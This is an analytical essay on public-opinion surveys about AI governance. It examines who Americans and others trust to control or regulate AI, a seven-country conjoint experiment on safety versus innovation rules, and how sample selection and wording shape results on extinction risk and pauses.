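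Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. In Public First's 2024 survey, more people chose rapid development when the cautious option let other countries take the lead. Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but the wording also differed. "Potentially" makes the loss of the lead less certain, and "stricter rules" may sound like a smaller sacrifice than going more slowly. Neither question offered a pause. To find out how much the fear of China reduces support for a pause, a pollster could describe the same pause to two random halves of a sample and tell only one half that China would keep developing AI.

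## Asking who should control the most powerful AI

A pause does not settle who would run the most powerful AI afterward, and people may have no candidate in mind. In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above".

### Seven possible answers

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed the survey results. Respondents first rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it was for a responsible entity to oversee the most capable AI systems. Of these respondents, 78% gave a rating of at least 6, and 48% gave a 10. They were then asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them". The seven possible answers, shown in random order, were a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms,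 the US government, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

Among people who chose something other than "none", more than half picked one of the two partnerships. That puts a minimum on the size of the "none" group. Let *n* be its share of the sample. Neither partnership was more popular than "none", so together they got at most 2*n*. They also got more than half of the remaining 1 − *n*:

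2*n* > (1 − *n*) ÷ 2, which gives *n* > 1/5.

At least a fifth of respondents therefore chose "none", and the partnerships may not have had majority support. If 30% chose "none", for example, the partnerships' combined support could have been as low as just over 35% of the whole sample.

Sargent and colleagues conclude that the public prefers collaborative arrangements, but the two partnerships would distribute control very differently. A multinational partnership would move some decisions outside American control. A public-private partnership could consist of the US government and the three largest developers, which would leave fewer independent decision-makers than there are now. Respondents may also have had different members in mind for the multinational partnership, since the answer option didn't specify whether China would belong.

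The question also combined operating AI with overseeing it, so someone who wants companies to operate AI and a federal agency to oversee them could reasonably have picked private firms, the US government or a public-private partnership.

### What "none of the above" could mean

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none" as a way of giving no opinion or declining to answer. The list had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had few other ways to say so. But people who literally meant "none of the above" were rejecting every candidate, which is an opinion.

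The researchers' statistical model gives some support to the no-opinion reading. It estimates how people's traits and other answers affect the odds of choosing each option instead of "none":

ln(probability of the option ÷ probability of "none") = constant + Σ (coefficient × trait).

People who rated US leadership in AI as more important were more likely to choose every other option over "none". For a multinational partnership, the coefficient was 0.162 per point, so someone who rated US leadership at 10 had e^(5 × 0.162) ≈ 2.2 times the odds of choosing that partnership over "none" as someone who rated it at 5. For a foreign government, the odds were about 3.4 times as high. Caring about American leadership is an odd reason to entrust AI to a foreign government, so the result makes more sense if many people who gave low ratings were less interested in the subject and chose "none" for that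 reason.

Men and people with household incomes above $50,000 were also more likely to choose either partnership over "none". In other surveys, women and poorer people are more often unsure about AI. When YouGov asked in spring 2026 how AI would affect people's own lives, 15% of women and 9% of men were not sure, as were 15% of people with family incomes below $50,000 and 8% of those with more.

Inattention may matter too. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to an earlier survey on AI, reports a link between inattention and non-response. The researchers measured non-response partly by whether people ticked "none of the above", but on a different kind of question, where people could tick several items.

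Some of the evidence fits better with people choosing "none" because they rejected the institutions listed than because they didn't care. If indifference explained most of these answers, people who thought monitoring AI was vital should have been more willing than others to name an institution. They were more likely than others to choose a multinational partnership or the US government over "none", but no more likely to choose a public-private partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

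Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute also suggests that distrust of everyone can be an informed view. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and the share was 26% among those who scored best on a quiz about AI. People hiding a lack of knowledge should have been rarer in that group. However, the question asked whose guidance people trusted, not who they would let run AI.

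A third group may have wanted someone who wasn't on RAND's list. The list had no scientific body and no non-profit organisation, although the earlier question about oversight had mentioned a non-profit. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, university researchers were the most trusted to develop and manage AI in the public interest, with 50% expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them. The US military came next, with 49%, but RAND's respondents could not choose it separately from the rest of the government.

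Other people may have chosen "None of the above" because they thought nobody should operate such systems. RAND's question assumed that developers would keep building them, but 30% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey never wanted superhuman AI developed.

The random order is a small complication because, if the software shuffled "none of the above" with the other answers, some people saw it at the top of the list, where the phrase made no sense.

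The people who chose "None" were therefore probably a mixture of those with no opinion, those who distrusted every candidate and those whose preferred answer was missing. RAND could have separated them with a follow-up question, as Sturgis, Roberts and Smith did with respondents who chose the midpoint of a scale. Without one, the result doesn't show how many Americans are undecided or how many want control spread among several institutions.

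### Clear majorities against big tech

People give much clearer answers when a question presents corporate power as the problem. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports a September 2023 survey of 1,006 adults. Half of them read that Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft "dominate artificial intelligence" and then chose between two statements. Three in four chose the statement that such companies "should not have so much power" and must not be allowed to control "all aspects" of AI. The rest chose the one saying that the companies' dominance was fine because they could provide more effective and efficient services.

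Respondents chose between two statements, so acquiescence can't explain this result. But the popular statement described an extreme situation, since few people would want a handful of companies to control "all aspects" of any industry. Respondents also had no "not sure" option. The accelerator's numbered list of questions skips the third, which may have been a different version shown to the other half of the sample.

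The same survey asked about several remedies. The table shows the share choosing each answer.

| Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big tech should not have so much power over AI | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Break up the big AI companies | 68% | 71% | 67% |
| Create a public AI hub to compete with them | 73% | 84% | 69% |
| Have a federal agency regulate AI | 62% | 76% | 54% |
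| Give the government its own AI experts instead of using contractors | 62% | 82% | 44% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally critical of big tech and almost equally willing to break up AI companies. They differed much more on remedies that would give the government a larger role. If the half of the sample that judged big tech's power was representative of the whole sample, at least 22% (76 − 54) of Republicans wanted to limit that power but opposed a federal regulator.

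The most popular remedies would not put the government in sole control either. Breaking up companies would create more owners, and the public hub would be an additional choice for people and businesses "if they want to use it". Someone who wants more competition could therefore support both and oppose nationalising AI.

Support for giving the government more expertise was also lower when the question included an argument against it. At first, 77% supported a dedicated team of government experts. Support fell to 62% when a later question asked people to choose between government experts and contractors and mentioned the objection that government is already too big. Among Republicans, it fell from 65% to 44%. The wording changed in other ways too, and the same people answered both questions, so the objection may not account for the whole fall.

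YouGov asked whether people were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, without proposing a remedy. In March 2025, 74% were concerned, including 43% who were very concerned, and the total was the same a year later. Concentration of power ranked only eleventh on a list of 15 possible harms, and even the lowest-ranked, the reinforcement of societal biases, concerned 64%.

In the March 2025 survey, 76% were also concerned that AI could make surveillance states more powerful. Since 74% were concerned about companies, at least half the sample must have been concerned about both (74 + 76 − 100 = 50). Some may have been thinking of China, but people who worry about what their own government could do with AI have little reason to want that government to take over the companies' systems.

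### How the list changes the winner

The Fox News poll of December 2025 asked registered voters who should regulate AI. According to Balara, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The industry's lead is partly a result of dividing the government into three. Together, the states, Congress and the president got 61%, more than twice the industry's share. The order of the top three is uncertain too, because the 95% margin of error on the difference between the industry and Congress is about 4.5 points:

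1.96 × √((0.28 + 0.24 − 0.04²) ÷ 1,001) ≈ 0.045.

A shorter list produced a clearer preference. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered only the federal government and the states as options in early 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation and 15% wanted the states to. But people can favor federal leadership and still want states to have a say. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 31% supported letting the federal government block states from passing their own AI laws, while 40% opposed it.

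Adding experts to the list changes the result again. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, drawn from YouGov's panel in November and December 2025. Respondents trusted independent experts by far the most to decide how AI is developed and used, and trusted AI companies, including Anthropic, the least. In the spring 2026 survey reported in Fathom's *AI Governance*, independent experts also ranked first, but technology companies ranked second.

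| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | In order: international scientific organisations, national regulators, independent scientific organisations, AI companies |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
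| Balara, December 2025 | Who should regulate AI? | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, nobody about 10% |
| Fathom, spring 2026 | Whom do you trust to ensure guardrails on AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |

Trust in companies was 46 points higher in Fathom's survey than in Anthropic's. The questions may explain part of the gap, because trusting a company to put guardrails on its products gives it less power than trusting it to decide how AI is developed and used. The surveys may also have counted partial trust differently, which would help explain why trust in federal agencies was so much higher in Fathom's.

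Experts are a popular choice partly because the word is vague. "Independent experts" could mean a university laboratory that publishes advice or a board that can shut down a data centre. Respondents can picture competent, disinterested people without considering who would appoint them. A board with binding powers would also concentrate control, because a small group would decide how the most powerful AI is built.

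Respondents' choices also varied with their knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored highest on the quiz put international scientific organisations first, while those who scored lowest put the companies first. Low scorers may have assumed that the people who make a technology understand it best, or they may have known less about the dangers of leaving developers in charge.

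### Authority without trust

Anthropic found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it, and 19% trusted state and local government. So at least 32% wanted the government involved but trusted neither level to make those decisions (71 − 20 − 19).

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) describes a YouGov survey with a similar result. In July 2026, 71% of about 1,200 adults said big technology companies had too much power. But nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI. These included large technology companies, small businesses, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration. The Little Tech Association, which lobbies for smaller technology companies, commissioned the poll. Its director said people wanted "competition,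 not consolidation". That statement fits the answers about antitrust law better than those about AI, because many respondents did not trust small businesses to manage AI either.

People may accept an authority they don't trust if someone has to settle disputes. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49% wanted the US government to have the final say when it disagreed with AI companies about safety, while 15% wanted the companies to have it. When asked who could be better trusted to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the government. So at least 19% wanted the government to have the final say but didn't choose it over Anthropic as the more trusted judge of safety.

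Four months earlier, people had been more inclined to side with a company against the government. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a one-day poll of 1,976 adults in February, in which 67% said technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products could be used, even if the government disagreed. More respondents thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach (47%) than thought it was necessary for national security (29%). More also opposed (45%) than favoured (35%) using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply.

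The two polls need not conflict, because many people may support whoever is trying to restrain AI in a particular dispute. The February questions concerned limits on uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, where the company was trying to restrain AI. The June questions were about safety, and 81% of Verasight's respondents also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky system. Neither poll tested this idea, but it would explain why support for government authority varies so much depending on the example.

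### Public ownership and international projects

Pollsters seldom ask about nationalising AI companies, which would replace corporate control with government control. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), a pro-nationalisation article from the think tank People's Policy Project, describes a September poll in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Democrats were also the group most favourable to public experts and a public hub in the Vanderbilt survey, so the poll is weak evidence of what the whole country would accept.

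Verasight asked a sample of all Americans about a weaker form of public ownership, in which AI companies would transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the public. It randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. Support was 69% when the question named no one and 64% when it linked the proposal to Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. The effect of Sanders' name on the whole sample is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 4.5 points if the two groups were equal in size, or slightly more than 5 after allowing for weighting.

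Support for the fund is not necessarily support for government control of AI. A person could want a share of the profits but prefer to keep the current engineers and managers. The summary of the proposal describes who would own the stock, but not who would vote it or whether the fund could order a company to stop training a model. A question about nationalisation would need to specify those powers.

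International control raises a similar problem. Gallup found that majorities of Americans favoured multilateral cooperation in developing AI, but this doesn't show that they favoured international control, because countries can cooperate by sharing test results while keeping their own laboratories. When Fathom made people choose, 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), while 41% preferred the United States to keep full control of its AI trajectory. Republicans were the only group to favour national control.

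The narrow result contrasts with the 83% who told Fathom they supported slowing AGI development until the risks were better understood. Support became much more divided when the question specified international coordination, and fell further when it said that the United States would give up some control over its AI decisions. Some people who want a slowdown evidently don't want one if it means giving up that control. The RAND results are consistent with this. People who were more concerned about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none", but they weren't more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none".

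Fathom's other choices were also less one-sided than Vanderbilt's statements about big tech. Half of respondents preferred public AI infrastructure, while 37% preferred to rely on private companies. Shared decision-making beat leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Both results favor public involvement, but public infrastructure can exist alongside private laboratories, and decisions can be shared without one body taking charge.

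None of these questions describes a single international laboratory that would build the most powerful AI and replace its competitors. Someone who supports international coordination might oppose such a laboratory because it would put so much power in one place. To find out whether they do, a pollster has to separate public control from international control, as a seven-country conjoint experiment has done.

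## A seven-country experiment on safety, public control and international control

In December 2025, researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. The results, published in July 2026, show that respondents clearly preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation. They only slightly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, and international rules to national ones. By contrast, some polls report large majorities on who should govern AI.

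### Proposals put together at random

Each proposal had three features with two possible versions each, making eight possible proposals. The rules would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and they would apply at either the national or the international level. For each comparison, software drew two different proposals at random and respondents picked the one they preferred. Each respondent made nine comparisons, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

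In this conjoint experiment, respondents compared packages whose features varied at random. International proposals were paired with the goal of innovation as often as with safety, so the appeal of safety could not inflate support for international rules. It could in a poll that asked whether governments should agree on international rules to keep people safe from AI, since a respondent with no view on international rules might say yes because of the word "safe".

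Randomizing the packages doesn't remove the effect of loaded wording within a feature. Some of the preference for safety may come from the phrase "people's safety against AI harms", which mentions people and harms, while the alternative mentions neither. The researchers tried to limit the problem by describing both the benefits and dangers of AI before each set of comparisons.

A package can also make it easier to give an answer that sounds bad. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the example of people with sexist attitudes, who may not want to say openly that they prefer male immigrants but can pick a profile that happens to be male. In the AI experiment, someone who felt obliged to put safety first could pick an innovation proposal and tell themselves they liked its other features. Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022), in *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social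 Desirability Bias?*, tested this by comparing fully random packages with pairs that differed only in the sensitive feature. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, cite that work as evidence that the bias is low, though Horiuchi is an author of both articles.

### Computing a marginal mean

The researchers summarised the choices with marginal means. The marginal mean of a feature is the share of proposals with that feature that respondents chose, whatever else those proposals contained:

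marginal mean = times respondents chose a proposal with the feature ÷ times such a proposal appeared.

Here are five invented comparisons.

| Comparison | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government, national | Innovation, firms, national | 1 |
| 2 | Innovation, government, international | Safety, firms, international | 2 |
| 3 | Safety, firms, national | Innovation, government, international | 2 |
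| 4 | Safety, government, international | Safety, firms, national | 1 |
| 5 | Innovation, firms, international | Innovation, government, national | 1 |

Respondents chose three of the five safety proposals, so the marginal mean for safety is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. They chose two of the five innovation proposals, so the marginal mean for innovation is 40%, which is 20 points lower. The same choices give a marginal mean of 60% for government, so researchers can measure every feature from one set of answers.

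Both proposals in comparison 4 aim at safety, and both in comparison 5 aim at innovation. In each comparison, one proposal with the shared aim wins and the other loses, which pulls the marginal means for safety and innovation towards 50%. Of the three comparisons where the aims differed, the safety proposal won two (67%).

Marginal means are also safer for comparing groups of people. Most conjoint studies instead report how much a feature raises or lowers support relative to a baseline version. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) showed in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the choice of baseline can change the apparent size, and even the direction, of a difference between groups.

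### The overall result

The table shows the gap in percentage points between the two versions of each feature. A minus sign means respondents leaned toward the other version.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
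| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The overall gap for safety is about four times as large as either of the others. Because of ties, all the gaps understate how often people chose one version when they had to pick between the two. The proposals differed in aim in about 57% of comparisons. If *p* is the share who chose safety in those comparisons, then

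0.125 = 0.57 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)), which gives *p* ≈ 0.61.

Safety therefore beat innovation by about 61% to 39%. The same calculation gives government and international rules only about 52.5% each against their alternatives. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first on the screen 56% of the time, so a proposal's position affected their choices more than who would write the rules. Randomisation keeps this order effect from distorting the gaps.

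Safety also outweighed the other two features combined. Added together, the published effects imply that respondents would choose national safety rules written by firms about 53% of the time and international innovation rules written by governments about 47%. They would choose the most popular package, international safety rules written by governments, 59% of the time.

Careless answers make these gaps smaller than people's real preferences. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint experiments and showed people the same pair twice within minutes. Respondents made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If they picked the wrong proposal by mistake with probability *t* each time, then

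0.75 = 1 − 2*t*(1 − *t*), which gives *t* ≈ 0.15.

Mistakes at that rate shrink every gap to about 0.7 of its true size, so the true safety gap would be nearly 18 points and the other two about 4 each. The AI experiment did not include a repeated pair, so its own error rate is unknown, but this kind of correction leaves safety about four times as important as the other features.

The preference for government also grew during the survey. The researchers put the workplace, policing and war in random order. Compared with whichever topic came first, the government gap was 4.0 points larger for the second topic and 2.9 points larger for the third. For the average to be 2.9, the gap for the first topic must have been

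2.9 − (0 + 4.0 + 2.9) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6 points.

In their first comparisons, people were nearly indifferent between governments and firms. They may have needed a few comparisons to work out what they thought, or they may have grown tired and started choosing by a familiar word. The safety gap didn't change significantly with the order of the comparisons.

Preferences also varied with the subject of the rules. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace rules, but they preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for war. The preference for international rules was largest for war, at 5.0 points.

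### Differences between countries

Chinese respondents account for more than half of the overall preference for government over firms. In the other six countries, that preference averages only 1.6 points. China is the only closed autocracy in the experiment, and some people there may have hesitated to choose firms over the state, even as part of a package. Chinese respondents were also the only ones to prefer national rules, most strongly for war. Without them, the average preference for international rules would be 4.2 points.

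Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, but only because of their answers about the workplace. South Africans showed the same pattern, though their overall lean was small enough to be due to chance.

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two runs from about −0.9 to 1.7 points, so any average preference is very small. In Fathom's poll, Americans had narrowly preferred international coordination. Fathom asked about artificial general intelligence, a more alarming subject than workplace software, but Americans in the experiment had no clear preference even when the rules covered AI in war.

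The estimates are less precise in some countries than the samples of about 2,000 suggest. Too few people with little education took part in India, so the weighting counted some respondents as more than 17 people. When the average weight is 1, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

*n* ÷ (1 + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. For India this is 2,060 ÷ (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307. India's small preferences for safety and for government could therefore be chance. The American sample needed little weighting and keeps an effective size of about 1,900.

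### Rating the same proposals

After each choice, respondents rated both proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Even the less popular proposals averaged above the midpoint of 4. Adding up the published effects gives about 4.8 for the most popular proposal and 4.5 for the least popular, national innovation rules written by firms.

The difference of about a third of a point is much smaller than the distance between support and opposition, so a pollster who presented only the least popular package might well report that people supported it. As in the Future of Life Institute's survey, people could approve of competing proposals.

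Ratings also depend on how people use a scale. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute mainly to response style. A forced choice removes that difference because nobody can choose both proposals.

### Elite respondents

The researchers compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The safety gap was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the government gap was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not differ significantly on national or international rules.

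If policymakers resemble the elite group, they may underestimate how much the public cares about safety and overestimate how much it wants governments in charge. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and nationality may explain part of the difference. People with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample, 35% of the Chinese sample and about 13% of the British, German and American samples. Elite respondents therefore probably came disproportionately from India and China, which had the smallest safety gaps. China also had by far the largest preference for government. Comparing elite and other respondents within each country would show how much of the difference remains.

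### Options missing from the experiment

None of the eight proposals would have paused or banned AI, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would choose a halt over safety rules. Many might have chosen a halt if it had been offered. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when Americans chose among four courses for AI companies, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. An earlier conjoint experiment in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China did cover prohibiting AI systems, and views on this varied considerably by country.

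Each feature had two versions, so the sizes of the gaps also depend on how different those versions were. "Safety" and "innovation" are contrasting goals, whereas a respondent may expect governments and firms to write similar rules after consulting each other. Who had authority might have mattered much more if the choice had been between a single company and an elected parliament. The experiment also left out independent experts, the most trusted group in several polls.

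Respondents had to interpret the labels for themselves. "International level" could mean a treaty between democracies or one that included both the United States and China. Some people may have thought that "technology firms" would know best how to make AI safe. The question was about who would develop regulations, so choosing government did not mean supporting a government laboratory or putting the most powerful AI under one body's control.

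The samples came from the online panels of Dynata, a commercial survey company, with quotas for age, gender and education. They were not random samples of each country. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

### Large majorities and small gaps

The conjoint experiment's results on safety broadly match those from direct questions. Majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries told YouGov in 2025 that effective regulation mattered more than encouraging AI development. In the experiment, Germans chose safety over innovation about 68% of the time when the proposals differed in aim.

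The experiment's findings on authority are harder to reconcile with other surveys. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Yet when Americans in the conjoint experiment had to choose between government rules and firms' rules, they chose government rules only about 52.5% of the time.

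These results can all be right. A question about one proposed authority measures whether people want oversight, and they may picture no oversight as the alternative. In the experiment, by contrast, somebody would regulate AI whichever proposal won. The word "safety" may also explain much of the 86%. People who distrust companies may distrust the government too, as the popularity of "none of the above" in RAND's survey suggested. The large majorities are good evidence that people want somebody to check AI companies, but weak evidence that they want a particular institution to do it.

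People may have strong preferences even where the average gaps are small, because opposing preferences cancel out. If half the public strongly wanted government rules and the other half just as strongly wanted firms to write them, the gap would be zero. The average also hid differences over whether rules should be national or international. People who favoured international cooperation in general had a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while those who put national sovereignty first had almost no preference either way. A government that proposed an international AI authority would therefore find more committed supporters than the overall 2.9-point gap suggests, but mainly among people who already favoured international cooperation.

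## The same question put to different groups of people

Agreement with one statement about AI has ranged from about 40% to 96%, depending on whom researchers asked. In that statement, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement.

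| Who answered | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, estimated from a Prolific sample | June 2023 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | about 40% |
| People at a Harvard talk on AI extinction risk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same people, afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

The 70% comes from a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Six weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked 2,407 people on Prolific about the sentence and estimated that 59% of adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Among those who took a side, the estimate is 69% agreement, so the two surveys may differ mainly in how many people took a side. A UK government survey of several countries found agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

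Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, invited every Harvard undergraduate and got 326 answers. They then dropped 53 people who failed a reading check. The check was a statement that the student had been abducted by an alien while using AI, with an instruction to choose the second answer, "disagree". Anyone who missed the instruction and honestly answered "strongly disagree" failed the check.

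Computer science students were over-represented among the rest, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the sentence about extinction. Agreement among all undergraduates may therefore have been somewhat below 40%. When the survey asked students to name their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 of the 134 answers were about job losses and nine were about extinction.

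### An evening talk at Harvard

The people who agreed almost unanimously had chosen to attend an evening event on AI existential risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at this public lecture, held on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes summarizing the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human data. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

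About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 did so afterwards. The researchers could match 89 people who had done both, and the 93% and 96% refer to this group, which means 83 people agreed before the talk and 85 after it. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was because people picked one of seven ranges, and the middle ranges were 20 points wide, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. Fifty-four of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

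Newcomers changed their estimates most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

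All the groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. People who already knew the arguments presumably had less to learn from hearing them again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but that interpretation rests on two people who lowered their estimates. The experts also classified themselves, and only after the talk.

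The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views the same evening. It offers little evidence on whether the change lasts, and the effects of the political statements that Battiston and colleagues tested had faded within two months. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the occasion called for it. The 40 who completed only the first survey may have included those the talk put off. Kestin pressed Soares on weak points, but nobody on stage argued the opposite case, as someone would in a Deliberative Poll. Soares was also one of the researchers measuring the effect of his own talk.

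The 93% is close to useless as a measure of public opinion, as Kestin and Soares largely concede when they discuss self-selection. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates, and 64 had no current affiliation with a university, so the word "Harvard" is a poor reason to compare this figure with the undergraduates' 40%.

### A survey in which opponents of a pause came first

Self-selection can be harder to spot when a survey has a large sample and quotas. An independent researcher asked Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research", and got 1,484 answers. More people disagreed than agreed, whereas in the 2023 polls on a six-month pause, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

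The researcher's summary gives no percentages, so the lead may have been small. If 45% disagreed and 40% agreed, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √((0.45 + 0.40 − 0.05²) ÷ 1,484) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points, and a lead of that size would be barely distinguishable from chance. But even a tie would be a long way from the other polls.

The use of paid online workers probably doesn't explain the majority against a pause. Respondents got 10 pence each for a task of about a minute, but Rethink Priorities also used Prolific in April 2023 and found twice as many supporters as opponents. That survey paid more and adjusted its results for education, income and party, while the later one had quotas only for sex, age and ethnicity. But the adjustments would have had to be enormous to turn a majority against a pause into a two-to-one lead for it.

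Low income is also an unlikely explanation. The researcher accepted that such small payments attract poorer people, but a sample with too many poor people should lean towards a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach among households with incomes below $50,000 and was not in the top three among richer households.

The study's title was "Do you support a pause on further AI research?", so people knew the topic before they decided to take part. Rethink Priorities had avoided this in its June 2023 survey by calling it "A survey about current attitudes". A revealing title could have attracted people who use AI at work and don't want its progress interrupted, but it could equally have attracted people who are frightened of AI. The study paid only 10 pence, and many people probably clicked on whatever was available. The title may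 matter, but there is no good reason to assume that it favoured opponents of a pause.

Before answering, respondents could watch two short videos of experts discussing extinction risk, and follow links to the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Earlier experiments suggest that such material raises support for a pause, if it has any effect. One 70-year-old woman wrote that the videos had made her consider the danger for the first time, while a 60-year-old man thought they were deepfakes. The videos lasted about two and a half minutes in total, but the median respondent finished the whole survey in 82 seconds, so most people cannot have watched both to the end. The opposition appeared despite this material and despite the agree/disagree format, which should also have favoured a pause because people tend to agree with statements put to them.

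The remaining difference is the proposal itself. The Prolific statement was about pausing "further AI research", which would include a university group's work on cancer scans, whereas the 2023 polls were about pausing "some kinds of AI development". When Public First offered a ban on new AI research, more people called it a bad idea than wanted it immediately. The Prolific statement also gave no date or condition for ending the pause. When Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations were in place, only 16% opposed it.

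The statement also didn't specify who else would stop. In their comments, a significant number of people said they would support a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up. Others supported the pause for reasons unrelated to extinction, most commonly job losses. One student who rejected the idea of extinction risk wanted a pause because of the electricity that data centres use.

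The most likely explanations are that the proposal was broad and had no end, because the other features either should have raised support or were also present in a survey that found a majority for a pause. But the researcher changed everything at once, so nobody can tell how much each feature changed support. A split-sample experiment would have cost no more than the survey itself, which had a budget of £200. With two random halves of 742 people each, the researcher could have detected a difference in support of a little over 5 points between "AI research" and a more limited description.

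### What weighting can repair

Pollsters usually answer worries about samples like these by saying they weighted the results. Whether weighting helps depends on why the sample differs from the population.

Suppose that 40% of a country's adults use AI regularly and 60% don't, and that 50% of regular users and 70% of other people support a pause. True support is

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62%.

An online panel has too many regular AI users, 70% instead of 40%, so its raw result is only 56%. If the users and non-users on the panel think like those outside it, weighting by AI use restores the correct result of 62%.

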